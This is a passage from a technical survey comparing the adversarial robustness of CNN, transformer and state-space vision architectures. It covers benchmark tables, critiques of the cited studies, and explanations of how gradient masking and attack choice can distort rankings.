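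The experiment compared GRACE with TeCoA and PMG-AFT, two methods that adversarially fine-tune CLIP, using models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and the overall adversarial score is the average of the last four columns of the results table.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Altered ImageNet, attacked | Eight other datasets, attacked | Difficult photographs, not attacked |
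|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 17.26% | 20.78% | 7.48% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 26.80% | 18.87% | 22.00% | 10.64% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 20.55% | 21.10% | 22.67% |

On the three columns that involve an attack, GRACE averages 22.4% and PMG-AFT 22.6%. GRACE's advantage over PMG-AFT is that it keeps clean accuracy 16 points higher at about the same robustness. When the average includes the last column, which involves no attack, GRACE scores 22.4%, PMG-AFT 19.6% and TeCoA 17.5%.

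The evidence on flatness has a similar problem. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian was about half as large for GRACE and TeCoA as for two methods with no robustness to attack, but of the four, only GRACE and TeCoA train on attacked images. The Hessian also covers only the trainable weights, which in GRACE are the small LoRA matrices, so GRACE's eigenvalues may not be fairly comparable with those of a fully fine-tuned network.

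In the ablation, plain LoRA fine-tuning had an adversarial score of 8.2%. Adding weight perturbations of equal rank in every layer raised it to 17.2%, but this step also introduced attacked images, so the gain cannot be attributed to flatness alone. A LoRA version of TeCoA, trained with attacked images but no weight perturbation, scored 22.5%, as high as GRACE, though its clean accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 74.2% for GRACE.

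Adapting the ranks to curvature raised the score from 17.2% to 22.2%. Both versions trained on attacked images, so this is the study's best evidence that how flattening is distributed across layers matters. Chopra and colleagues do not report the five-point gain separately for attacked and unattacked images, and they do not try assigning the same ranks to layers at random. They also tested robustness with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, which can fail when the gradients are uninformative.

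## Whole architectures trained and attacked alike

Components interact, so experiments on single components do not show how complete architectures compare. A direct comparison trains many architectures with the same data, attack and budget, then attacks them all in the same way. Liu, Tang and colleagues did this for 20 architectures and found that whether CNNs or transformers were more robust depended on the norm of the attack.

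### Twenty architectures, one recipe

They trained every network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, for 100 epochs in batches of 128. They used the same optimiser (AdamW, a variant of Adam), learning-rate schedule and data augmentation for all the networks. The tests used PGD and AutoAttack at the training budget, and PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 40. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of these attacks.

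In the table, "attention" includes hybrids that also use convolution. MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, which replaces attention with average pooling, are listed as "other". All accuracies outside the "standard training" column are for the adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean, standard training | Clean | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_1$ | Worst case |
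|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Attention | 12.4 | 88.3% | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | Attention | 17.0 | 90.7% | 77.7% | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT | Attention | 9.8 | 86.7% | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| CPVT | Attention | 9.5 | 90.3% | 78.6% | 36.7% | 30.2% | 39.2% | 28.5% |
| ViTAE | Attention | 23.2 | 88.2% | 75.4% | 33.2% | 29.7% | 40.0% | 28.1% |
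| MLP-Mixer | Other | 0.7 | 83.4% | 62.9% | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| PoolFormer | Other | 11.4 | 89.3% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 28.8% | 34.3% | 27.4% |
| CCT | Attention | 3.8 | 92.3% | 81.2% | 41.0% | 28.3% | 34.6% | 26.8% |
| VGG | CNN | 14.7 | 94.0% | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | Attention | 27.4 | 91.6% | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| LeViT | Attention | 6.7 | 89.0% | 77.1% | 39.9% | 26.3% | 29.6% | 25.0% |
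| MobileViT | Attention | 5.0 | 91.5% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 27.0% | 29.4% | 24.4% |
| BoTNet | Attention | 18.8 | 94.2% | 80.8% | 43.0% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 23.2% |
| WideResNet | CNN | 55.9 | 96.5% | 89.5% | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| DenseNet | CNN | 1.1 | 94.4% | 83.2% | 44.0% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 19.5% |
| PreActResNet | CNN | 23.5 | 95.9% | 88.0% | 45.8% | 18.6% | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| CeiT | Attention | 5.6 | 85.2% | 71.6% | 28.0% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 14.4% |
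| ResNet | CNN | 23.5 | 95.6% | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| ResNeXt | CNN | 9.1 | 95.6% | 87.1% | 42.7% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| CvT | Attention | 19.5 | 87.8% | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

ResNet is more accurate than PVTv2 under AutoAttack (45.4% to 38.2%) but less accurate in the worst case (14.3% to 33.5%). On average, the six CNNs are also more accurate than the 12 networks with attention under AutoAttack (44.0% to 37.9%) and less accurate in the worst case (17.9% to 24.9%). But the two groups overlap a lot. VGG, a plain CNN, has slightly higher worst-case accuracy than Swin, and CvT, a hybrid, has the lowest of all.

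Differences in size do not explain the reversal. ResNeXt and ViT both have between nine and ten million parameters, yet ResNeXt leads by 4.7 points under AutoAttack and trails by 17.1 points in the worst case. Liu, Tang and colleagues report similar patterns after TRADES training.

Training every network with the same recipe does not necessarily make the comparison fair. Even with standard training, most of the networks with attention were several points less accurate than the CNNs, so 100 epochs on a small dataset may have been too little for them. Some recipes also work badly for one family. Liu, Tang and colleagues based their settings partly on *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* by Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), which they cite for the finding that adversarially trained vision transformers converge badly on ImageNet with AutoAugment. They had used AutoAugment on CIFAR-10, but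 because of this finding they switched to standard augmentation on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

### Why the order depends on the norm

Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 exposes a network to changes of at most 0.031 in any pixel value. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 can change 100 pixel values by 0.15 each, and one with an $\ell_1$ budget of 40 can change 400 values by 0.1 each. These changes are three to five times as large as any in training, but they affect far fewer pixels.

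The slope of the loss shows how a network can resist one kind of attack better than another. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the loss rises by roughly the budget times the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient. The budget is multiplied instead by the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm for an $\ell_2$ attack, and by its largest absolute entry for an $\ell_1$ attack. Suppose network A has the gradient from the earlier FGSM example, with an entry of 0.01 for each of the 3,072 pixel values, while network B's gradient has entries of 0.08 for 300 pixel values and zero for the rest.

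| Attack | Rise in loss, network A | Rise in loss, network B |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 1.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |
| $\ell_1$, budget 40 | 0.40 | 3.20 |

Network B is harder to attack in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and much easier to attack in the other two, because its loss depends heavily on a few pixels. ResNet may resemble network B, and PVTv2 may resemble network A, but Liu, Tang and colleagues do not report the gradient norms needed to test this. They themselves conjecture that CNNs overfit to the $\ell_\infty$ attacks used in training.

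The size of the reversal also depends on the attack budgets. The $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 is three times the 0.5 that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, and smaller budgets would have reduced the effect of the unfamiliar attacks. ResNet's worst-case accuracy is 14.3%, almost entirely because of the $\ell_1$ attack, which alone reduces accuracy to 15.9%. ResNet is the better of the two networks for a defender who expects only $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

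### Is sparsity the reason?

Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute the transformers' better worst-case accuracy to sparse weights, meaning that many weights are close to zero. Their argument uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Higher complexity allows a larger gap between training and test performance. For a linear two-class model whose weights have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\Theta$, trained on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, an attack with budget $\epsilon$ raises the upper limit on this complexity by

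$$\epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1 - 1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The factor $d^{1-1/p}$ is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10, if the limit is on the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, but 1 if it is on the $\ell_1$ norm, which favours sparse weights. They derive a similar bound for a single attention layer followed by a fully connected one, and conclude that sparse attention weights may explain why transformers generalise better to new attacks.

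This argument does not fit the results it is meant to explain. The factor $d^{1-1/p}$ comes from $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which can lower a linear model's score for the right class by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights. An $\ell_2$ attack can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ norm, and an $\ell_1$ attack by $\epsilon$ times the largest absolute weight. If either the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is bounded, neither amount grows with $d$. The theory therefore predicts an advantage for sparse models under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the transformers did worse than the CNNs, and does not explain the transformers' advantage under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks.

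They also measured sparsity in eight of the trained networks, as the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight.

| Network | Near-zero weights | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 65% | 29.2% |
| PVTv2 | 63% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | 41% | 32.2% |
| CvT | 21% | 8.8% |
| ResNet | 15% | 14.3% |
| DenseNet | 13% | 19.5% |
| VGG | 12% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet | 11% | 20.9% |

The three sparsest networks have the highest worst-case accuracy, but among the other five, the sparser networks tend to be less robust. The measure is also easy to distort. A single very large weight raises the threshold for all the others, and rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the ratio without changing what the network computes.

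To test the explanation, Liu, Tang and colleagues trained ResNet with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights. Worst-case accuracy rose by about two points, while the gap between ResNet and PVTv2 is 19 points. Stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy. Sparsity may help a little, but this result suggests that most of the gap has another cause.

### Attention and patch size

CoAtNet allows a cleaner test of attention, because each of its last three stages can use either attention or convolution. In variants of nearly equal size, worst-case accuracy was 30.3% with attention in all three stages and 27.6% with none. With attention in only the first of the three, it was 26.7%, lower than with none. The all-convolution version still beat ResNet by 13 points, so most of CoAtNet's advantage over ResNet must come from other design differences.

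Patch size matters more. Liu, Tang and colleagues trained PVTv2 with patches of 4-by-4 and 2-by-2 pixels and with single pixels as patches.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2, 4-by-4 patches | 76.0% | 38.2% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| PVTv2, 2-by-2 patches | 83.8% | 44.0% | 39.6% | 31.2% |
| PVTv2, single pixels | 87.5% | 46.6% | 24.8% | 21.1% |
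| ResNet | 87.9% | 45.4% | 15.9% | 14.3% |

With single-pixel patches, PVTv2 is about as accurate as ResNet on clean images and slightly more robust under AutoAttack, but its lead in worst-case accuracy shrinks by about two thirds. The reversal between ResNet and PVTv2 is therefore largely an effect of patch size. ViT's worst-case accuracy also falls with smaller patches, from 30.7% with 8-by-8 patches to 23.8% with 2-by-2 patches.

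Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that small patches make a transformer more local, like a CNN, so it is quicker to fit the texture of the training attacks. Another possibility is that large patches stop the loss from depending too heavily on individual pixels. Comparing the input gradients at each patch size would help decide between these explanations.

### Larger images and larger networks

Transformers' worst-case advantage is smaller on ImageNet. Using a recipe similar to the one for CIFAR-10, Liu, Tang and colleagues measured a worst-case accuracy of 24.8% for ViT and 20.1% for ResNet, a gap of 4.7 points compared with 14.9 on CIFAR-10. Both networks were also far sparser than on CIFAR-10, with 95% of ViT's weights and 92% of ResNet's near zero.

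*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks for $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, all adversarially trained with three-step PGD and a budget of 4/255. Their accuracies come from ARES, a benchmark by Chang Liu, Dong and colleagues, and Reznik and colleagues confirmed them on the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
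|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

ViT-B beats ResNet-101 by 7.5 points under AutoAttack, but it has almost twice as many parameters. Reznik and colleagues also note that ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule with ordinary gradient descent, while the other three models trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation.

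ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a much better comparison, because they are nearly the same size and were trained similarly. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 of 1,000 images, but this is weak evidence of a difference because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. ConvNeXt-L beats ResNet-101 by 18 points although both are CNNs, so on ImageNet the choice between convolution and attention seems to matter less than size, training and design details.

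### When the recipe changes the winner

For years, WideResNets had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViTs with TRADES and 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. They compared the ViTs with WideResNets from earlier studies, all with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The number after the slash in a ViT's name is its patch size.

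| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images (millions) | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 1 | 400 | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 20 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 1 | 400 | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 50 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 50 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 50 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
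| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With equal data and epochs, ViT-B/2 beats WideResNet-70-16 by only 0.6 points, and even this lead depends on $\beta$, the weight of the TRADES penalty. Wu, Song and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 3 for ViT after comparing several values by test accuracy, whereas 5 had worked best for WideResNets. With a $\beta$ of 5, ViT-B/2 reached 70.98%, and with a $\beta$ of 6 it matched the WideResNet's 70.69%. ViT-B/2 has a clearer advantage in efficiency, with a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per image.

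Data and training time had larger effects. WideResNet-70-16 gained seven points from newer generated images and a longer schedule, and ViT-L/2 gained 2.8 points from training five times as long. ViT depends heavily on generated images. In 1,000-epoch runs tested with 40-step PGD, ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% robust accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% when 90% of its training images were generated. This helps explain why ViT was well behind WideResNet in the 20-architecture comparison, which used no generated images.

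Changing the optimiser reversed the ranking of two networks. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with SGD, the usual choice for WideResNets, and with Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and varies only the direction.

| Optimiser | WideResNet-28-10, clean | ViT-B/2, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | ViT-B/2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 92.44% | 75.06% | 67.31% | – |
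| Lion | 92.47% | 94.35% | 67.42% | 71.31% |

With SGD, the WideResNet is 17 points more accurate on clean images, and with Lion, the ViT is two points more accurate. The ViT trained with SGD has no AutoAttack result. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was probably well below 67%, because the ViT trained only on CIFAR-10 had a higher clean accuracy, 77%, and withstood PGD on only 57% of images. The learning rate for SGD came from the WideResNet recipe, so tuning it for the ViT might have narrowed the gap. A researcher who used the standard WideResNet recipe for both networks would have concluded that the WideResNet was the better design.

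Larger comparisons of public networks have the same problem. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 vision networks, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13.4%. The attacks were random noise, masks, corruptions and style changes, so the exact figures may not apply to gradient attacks with a small perturbation budget. They are still a reason to doubt any ranking of architectures that ignores size.

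### State-space models

Vision state-space models are a newer alternative to attention. They read the patches of an image as a sequence and update an internal state $h_t$ after each patch $x_t$:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

The output $y_t$ can therefore depend on all earlier patches, but the computation grows only linearly with the number of patches, whereas for full attention it grows quadratically. Mamba-type models also let the parameters of this update depend on the input. VMamba scans the image in four directions, and MambaVision combines the method with attention.

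Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, attacked public ImageNet networks that had no adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

| Family | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| MambaVision | 46.2% | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 36.4% | 49.1% | 51.3% |
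| Swin | 28.9% | 48.0% | 54.8% |
| ViT | 2.3% | 11.0% | 24.2% |

The state-space models clearly lead Swin at the smallest size, but Swin overtakes them at the largest. Every network's accuracy fell almost to zero under 20-step PGD, so, as with NERO-Net, resistance to FGSM is weak evidence of true robustness.

Malik and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with TRADES and attacked them with 100-step PGD. On ImageNette, the small state-space model was the most robust, closely followed by Swin, with ViT last. On CIFAR-10, ViT was more robust than the state-space models. They point out that CIFAR-10 images are much smaller and give the networks far fewer patches. They did not run AutoAttack, so the order on either dataset could change under a stronger attack. As with ResNet and PVTv2, the resolution at which a network processes an image seems to affect which design does best.

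### Leaderboards

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their lowest robust accuracy measured under any accepted attack. In early April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images led the CIFAR-10 ranking for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The same network with MeanSparse, a method that makes a trained network's features sparser, ranked second. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

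Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% for ViT-L/2, which would put it first, but the ranking did not include it. They trained their ViT for as many epochs as the leading WideResNet, with fewer and lower-quality generated images, so this is better evidence for ViT than the comparison at 2,000 epochs. However, the optimiser and other settings differed.

On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 led RobustBench with 42.66%. An adapted attack again brought the version with MeanSparse below it, from 44.78% to 42.25%. ViT-B/2 practically tied with the original WideResNet at 42.74%, using the same number of epochs and generated images. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07%, but with three times as many epochs.

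A transformer, Swin-L with MeanSparse, has the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet, 62.12% at a budget of 4/255 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). An adapted attack might lower this figure, as happened on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. WideResNets lead on small images and Swin on large ones, but their scores also depend on how much data and computing power their developers had.

### The cost in clean accuracy

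To measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 networks from RobustBench with the published accuracy of the same architectures after standard training. Where no such figure existed, he used the figure for a related architecture. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Networks | Loss, all matches | Exact matches | Loss, exact matches |
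|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 41 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 10 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 30 | 8.5 |

The figure of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 looks too high. For the WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a drop of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the accuracy he gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. His CIFAR-100 baseline for WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%. The average over exact matches is more trustworthy, although it covers only ten networks.

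The ImageNet baselines have a different weakness. Bunzel used the original training recipes where possible, while some of the robust networks had modern training, so the measured loss of accuracy may be too small. The robust network that came closest to the typical accuracy of standard networks on ImageNet was a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* by Singh, Croce and Hein (2023). Its clean accuracy was about 81.5%, one percentage point below the median for standard networks that used no extra data.

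VanillaBench does not compare how much clean accuracy CNNs and transformers lose to adversarial training. In the 20-architecture comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.7 points for the CNNs and 12.3 for the networks with attention. The order is reversed in the public ImageNet networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured, where ResNet-50 lost 12.4 points and Swin-B lost 8.0. Those networks differed in training recipe and size, so neither result shows that one family inherently loses more.

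Vision models may differ more consistently from some language models. According to *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025), adversarial training makes vision models more robust but less accurate on new data. Encoder language models, which turn text into features for tasks such as classification, lose little accuracy but gain only limited robustness. Decoder models, which generate text, become more robust when training perturbs the signals in several of their layers.

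The proposed explanation is that perturbed examples improve robustness when they leave the *data manifold*, the lower-dimensional surface on which realistic data lie, and improve accuracy on new data when they stay close to it. The paper finds that vision and decoder models have low intrinsic dimensionality in their early layers (their features vary in relatively few independent ways), which makes perturbed examples more likely to leave the surface. Encoder models have their lowest dimensionality in later layers. Perturbing the lowest-dimensional layer instead of the input during training made encoder models much more robust with comparable accuracy on new data, and took 25–33% less GPU time. This supports the explanation for encoder models, but it does not predict whether a CNN or a vision transformer should lose more accuracy.

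## How the landscape can mislead the attacks used for comparison

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because an attack can miss a damaging perturbation that exists. If $\rho$ is the true robust accuracy and $m$ the share of images on which the attack misses one, the measured accuracy is $\rho + m$. The measured gap between designs A and B is then

$$(\rho_A - \rho_B) + (m_A - m_B).$$

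A weak attack still gives the right robustness gap between two architectures if it misses equally often on both. But the miss rate $m$ depends on the loss surface the attack has to climb, and that surface may differ between architectures.

### Why an attack can stop short

The problem first became prominent with defences that hid a network's gradients, as many early defences did (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, *Defense That Attacks*, 2025). Researchers including Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) showed that attacks adapted to such a defence could easily get past it. Hiding gradients in this way, known as gradient masking, can also be an accidental side effect of the architecture or the training.

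One cause is rounding in a saturated softmax. The input gradient $J^\top(p - y)$ shrinks as the network becomes more confident, but PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so a small gradient would be harmless in exact arithmetic. In a two-class network that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit is about 17 above the other. Its term then drops out of the gradient, and PGD follows only the other class's term. At a gap of about 104, that term also rounds to zero and PGD stops moving. When Walter and colleagues multiplied a last layer by 100, a gap of 2 became 200.

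Gradients can also vanish inside the network, when the Jacobian $J$ is zero. For example, if a network begins by rounding every pixel value to one of 16 levels, its output is constant between the rounding thresholds. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though moving a pixel value across a threshold can change the answer. Rescaling the logits, which fixes a saturated softmax, does not help here. The attacker has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or use an attack that doesn't need gradients.

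Kinks and bumps cause a different failure, in which the gradient is large but accurate only over a short distance. Suppose the loss peaks when one pixel value changes by 3/255. PGD with a step size of 2/255 moves to 2/255, overshoots to 4/255 and then alternates between the two. Shorter steps would reach the peak, but they are also more likely to end on a low peak near the starting point and miss a higher one further away.

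Some defences make the network random, for example by adding new noise to the image at every evaluation. Each gradient is then computed from a slightly different function from the one the network will use next, so the attacker has to average over many random draws. Standard CNNs and transformers give the same output every time for a given image, so this matters less for comparing architectures.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can occur even when the gradients are good. PGD maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the right class, but the network's answer also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. On one CIFAR-10 image, PGD reduced the right class to 30%, but the strongest wrong class had only 20%, so the answer was still correct at a loss of 1.196. C&W, an attack that targets the gap between the right class and the strongest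 wrong one, left the right class at 35% but raised one wrong class to 57%, so it succeeded despite a lower loss of 1.057.

With ten classes, a model's prediction can be right at any cross-entropy loss up to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and wrong at any loss above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Between these values, the loss does not determine whether the attack has succeeded. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the ambiguous range extends to 6.9. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 images that C&W fooled, even though PGD reached a higher loss than C&W on those images, by 0.105 on average. Liu, Hu and colleagues put the frequency of such cases at 1.5% to 3%, which is larger than many of the gaps between architectures.

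### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail for different reasons, and it counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

| Part | How it searches | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far | Step size too long for the bumps |
| APGD with a ratio of logits | The same search with a different loss | Saturated softmax, and high loss without a wrong answer |
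| FAB | Looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of the highest loss | Dependence on the loss function and step size |
| Square | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's outputs | Uninformative gradients |

In its simplest form, the loss in the second row is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the right class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. It becomes positive exactly when a wrong class overtakes the right one. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged, so confidence alone cannot flatten it.

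As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note, AutoAttack does not certify robustness, so the robust accuracy it reports is only an upper bound. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested how loose that bound is by replacing the APGD part of AutoAttack with their own attack. On eight adversarially trained ResNet-34 networks, the modified version succeeded on an average of 0.41 percentage points more images than AutoAttack. The bound was fairly tight for these networks, but a half-point advantage under AutoAttack could still disappear under a stronger attack.

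### Published rankings under stronger attacks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet under both 10-step PGD and AutoAttack. For their adversarially trained networks, accuracy is higher under PGD by 5.0 points for ResNet-50, 3.1 for Swin-B and 1.8 for Swin-L. The networks rank the same under both attacks, but Swin-B's lead over ResNet-50 grows from 19.3 points under PGD to 21.2 under AutoAttack. ResNet-50's different training recipe may explain its larger drop. However, Swin-B's drop is almost twice Swin-L's, even though the two networks came from the same group and share a design. A correction from PGD to AutoAttack accuracy measured on one network therefore does not necessarily apply to a larger version of it.

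In the comparison of 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 by Liu, Tang and colleagues, the stronger attack changes the ranking of the architectures. The last column of the table gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy under PGD.

| Network | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 55.2% | 44.1% | 11.0 | 20% |
| PreActResNet | 54.9% | 45.8% | 9.0 | 16% |
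| ResNet | 54.2% | 45.4% | 8.8 | 16% |
| Swin | 48.6% | 41.3% | 7.3 | 15% |
| CeiT | 36.2% | 28.0% | 8.2 | 23% |

WideResNet ranks first of the 20 under PGD but third under AutoAttack, behind PreActResNet and ResNet. With PGD alone, the extra width would appear to improve robustness by one point, whereas AutoAttack shows a loss of 1.3 points.

These results give no reason to think that PGD is systematically worse at attacking one family than the other. When AutoAttack replaces PGD, accuracy falls by an average of 17.5% in relative terms for the six CNNs and 17.4% for the 12 networks with attention. The CNNs lose more percentage points, 9.3 on average against 7.9, because they had more images left for AutoAttack to break. The relative drop for individual networks ranges from 15% for Swin to 23% for CeiT, both of which use attention.

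That study used only PGD to measure accuracy under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, which account for most of PVTv2's 19-point lead over ResNet in worst-case accuracy. To erase that lead, a stronger attack would have to do far more extra damage to PVTv2 than to ResNet. There is some evidence that the $\ell_2$ figures are reliable for CNNs. On a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, Liu, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy under 500-step PGD was within a point of accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, at the same $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5. They did not run this test on a transformer or with $\ell_1$ attacks.

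Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) addresses cases where the loss is high but the model still classifies the input correctly. It first lowers the probability of the right class, as PGD does. In later stages it lowers the second-largest probability, then the third-largest and so on, which concentrates the probability on a single wrong class. With 100 steps, it runs through five stages of ten steps each, twice.

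Liu, Hu and colleagues applied it to public, adversarially trained ImageNet networks with a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one. XCiT is a transformer whose attention relates feature channels instead of patches, and RaWideResNet is a variant of WideResNet. The accuracies in the table are converted from their attack success rates.

| Network | Clean | C&W | PGD | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
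| Swin-L | 78.6% | 34.0% | 32.7% | 32.0% | 29.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | 73.4% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| XCiT-L12 | 73.8% | 23.6% | 20.4% | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| ViT-B | 68.4% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

Swin-L is more accurate than ConvNeXt-L under PGD and APGD but less accurate under C&W and SDM, so the choice of attack can change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Swin-L's accuracy is 3.0 points lower under SDM than under PGD, while the other models' accuracy drops by only 1.2 to 1.7 points. The table does not show which design is better, because the gap between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L is below one point under both PGD and SDM, and the two models came from different groups with different training recipes. AutoAttack would have helped to compare them, but Liu, Hu and colleagues ran it only on Swin-L, where it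 took 112 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about three for SDM. Swin-L's accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.5%, almost the same as under SDM.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also develop during training, especially when each training perturbation is built with a single FGSM step. This takes much less computation than PGD, but it can lead to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks this way on PathMNIST, a dataset of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. On average over three runs, the networks correctly classified 34% of clean images, 78% of FGSM images and 0.6% of PGD images.

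They explain the collapse by the shape of the loss near the image. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear over the length of an FGSM step, so a full step does about as much damage as PGD. But every training perturbation has the same length, so the network can lower its training loss by correcting only the points where the steps land. Shortly before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean image and the training point, and the loss rises in the region between them until the network misclassifies that region. PGD's shorter steps can land there, but FGSM's full step passes over it.

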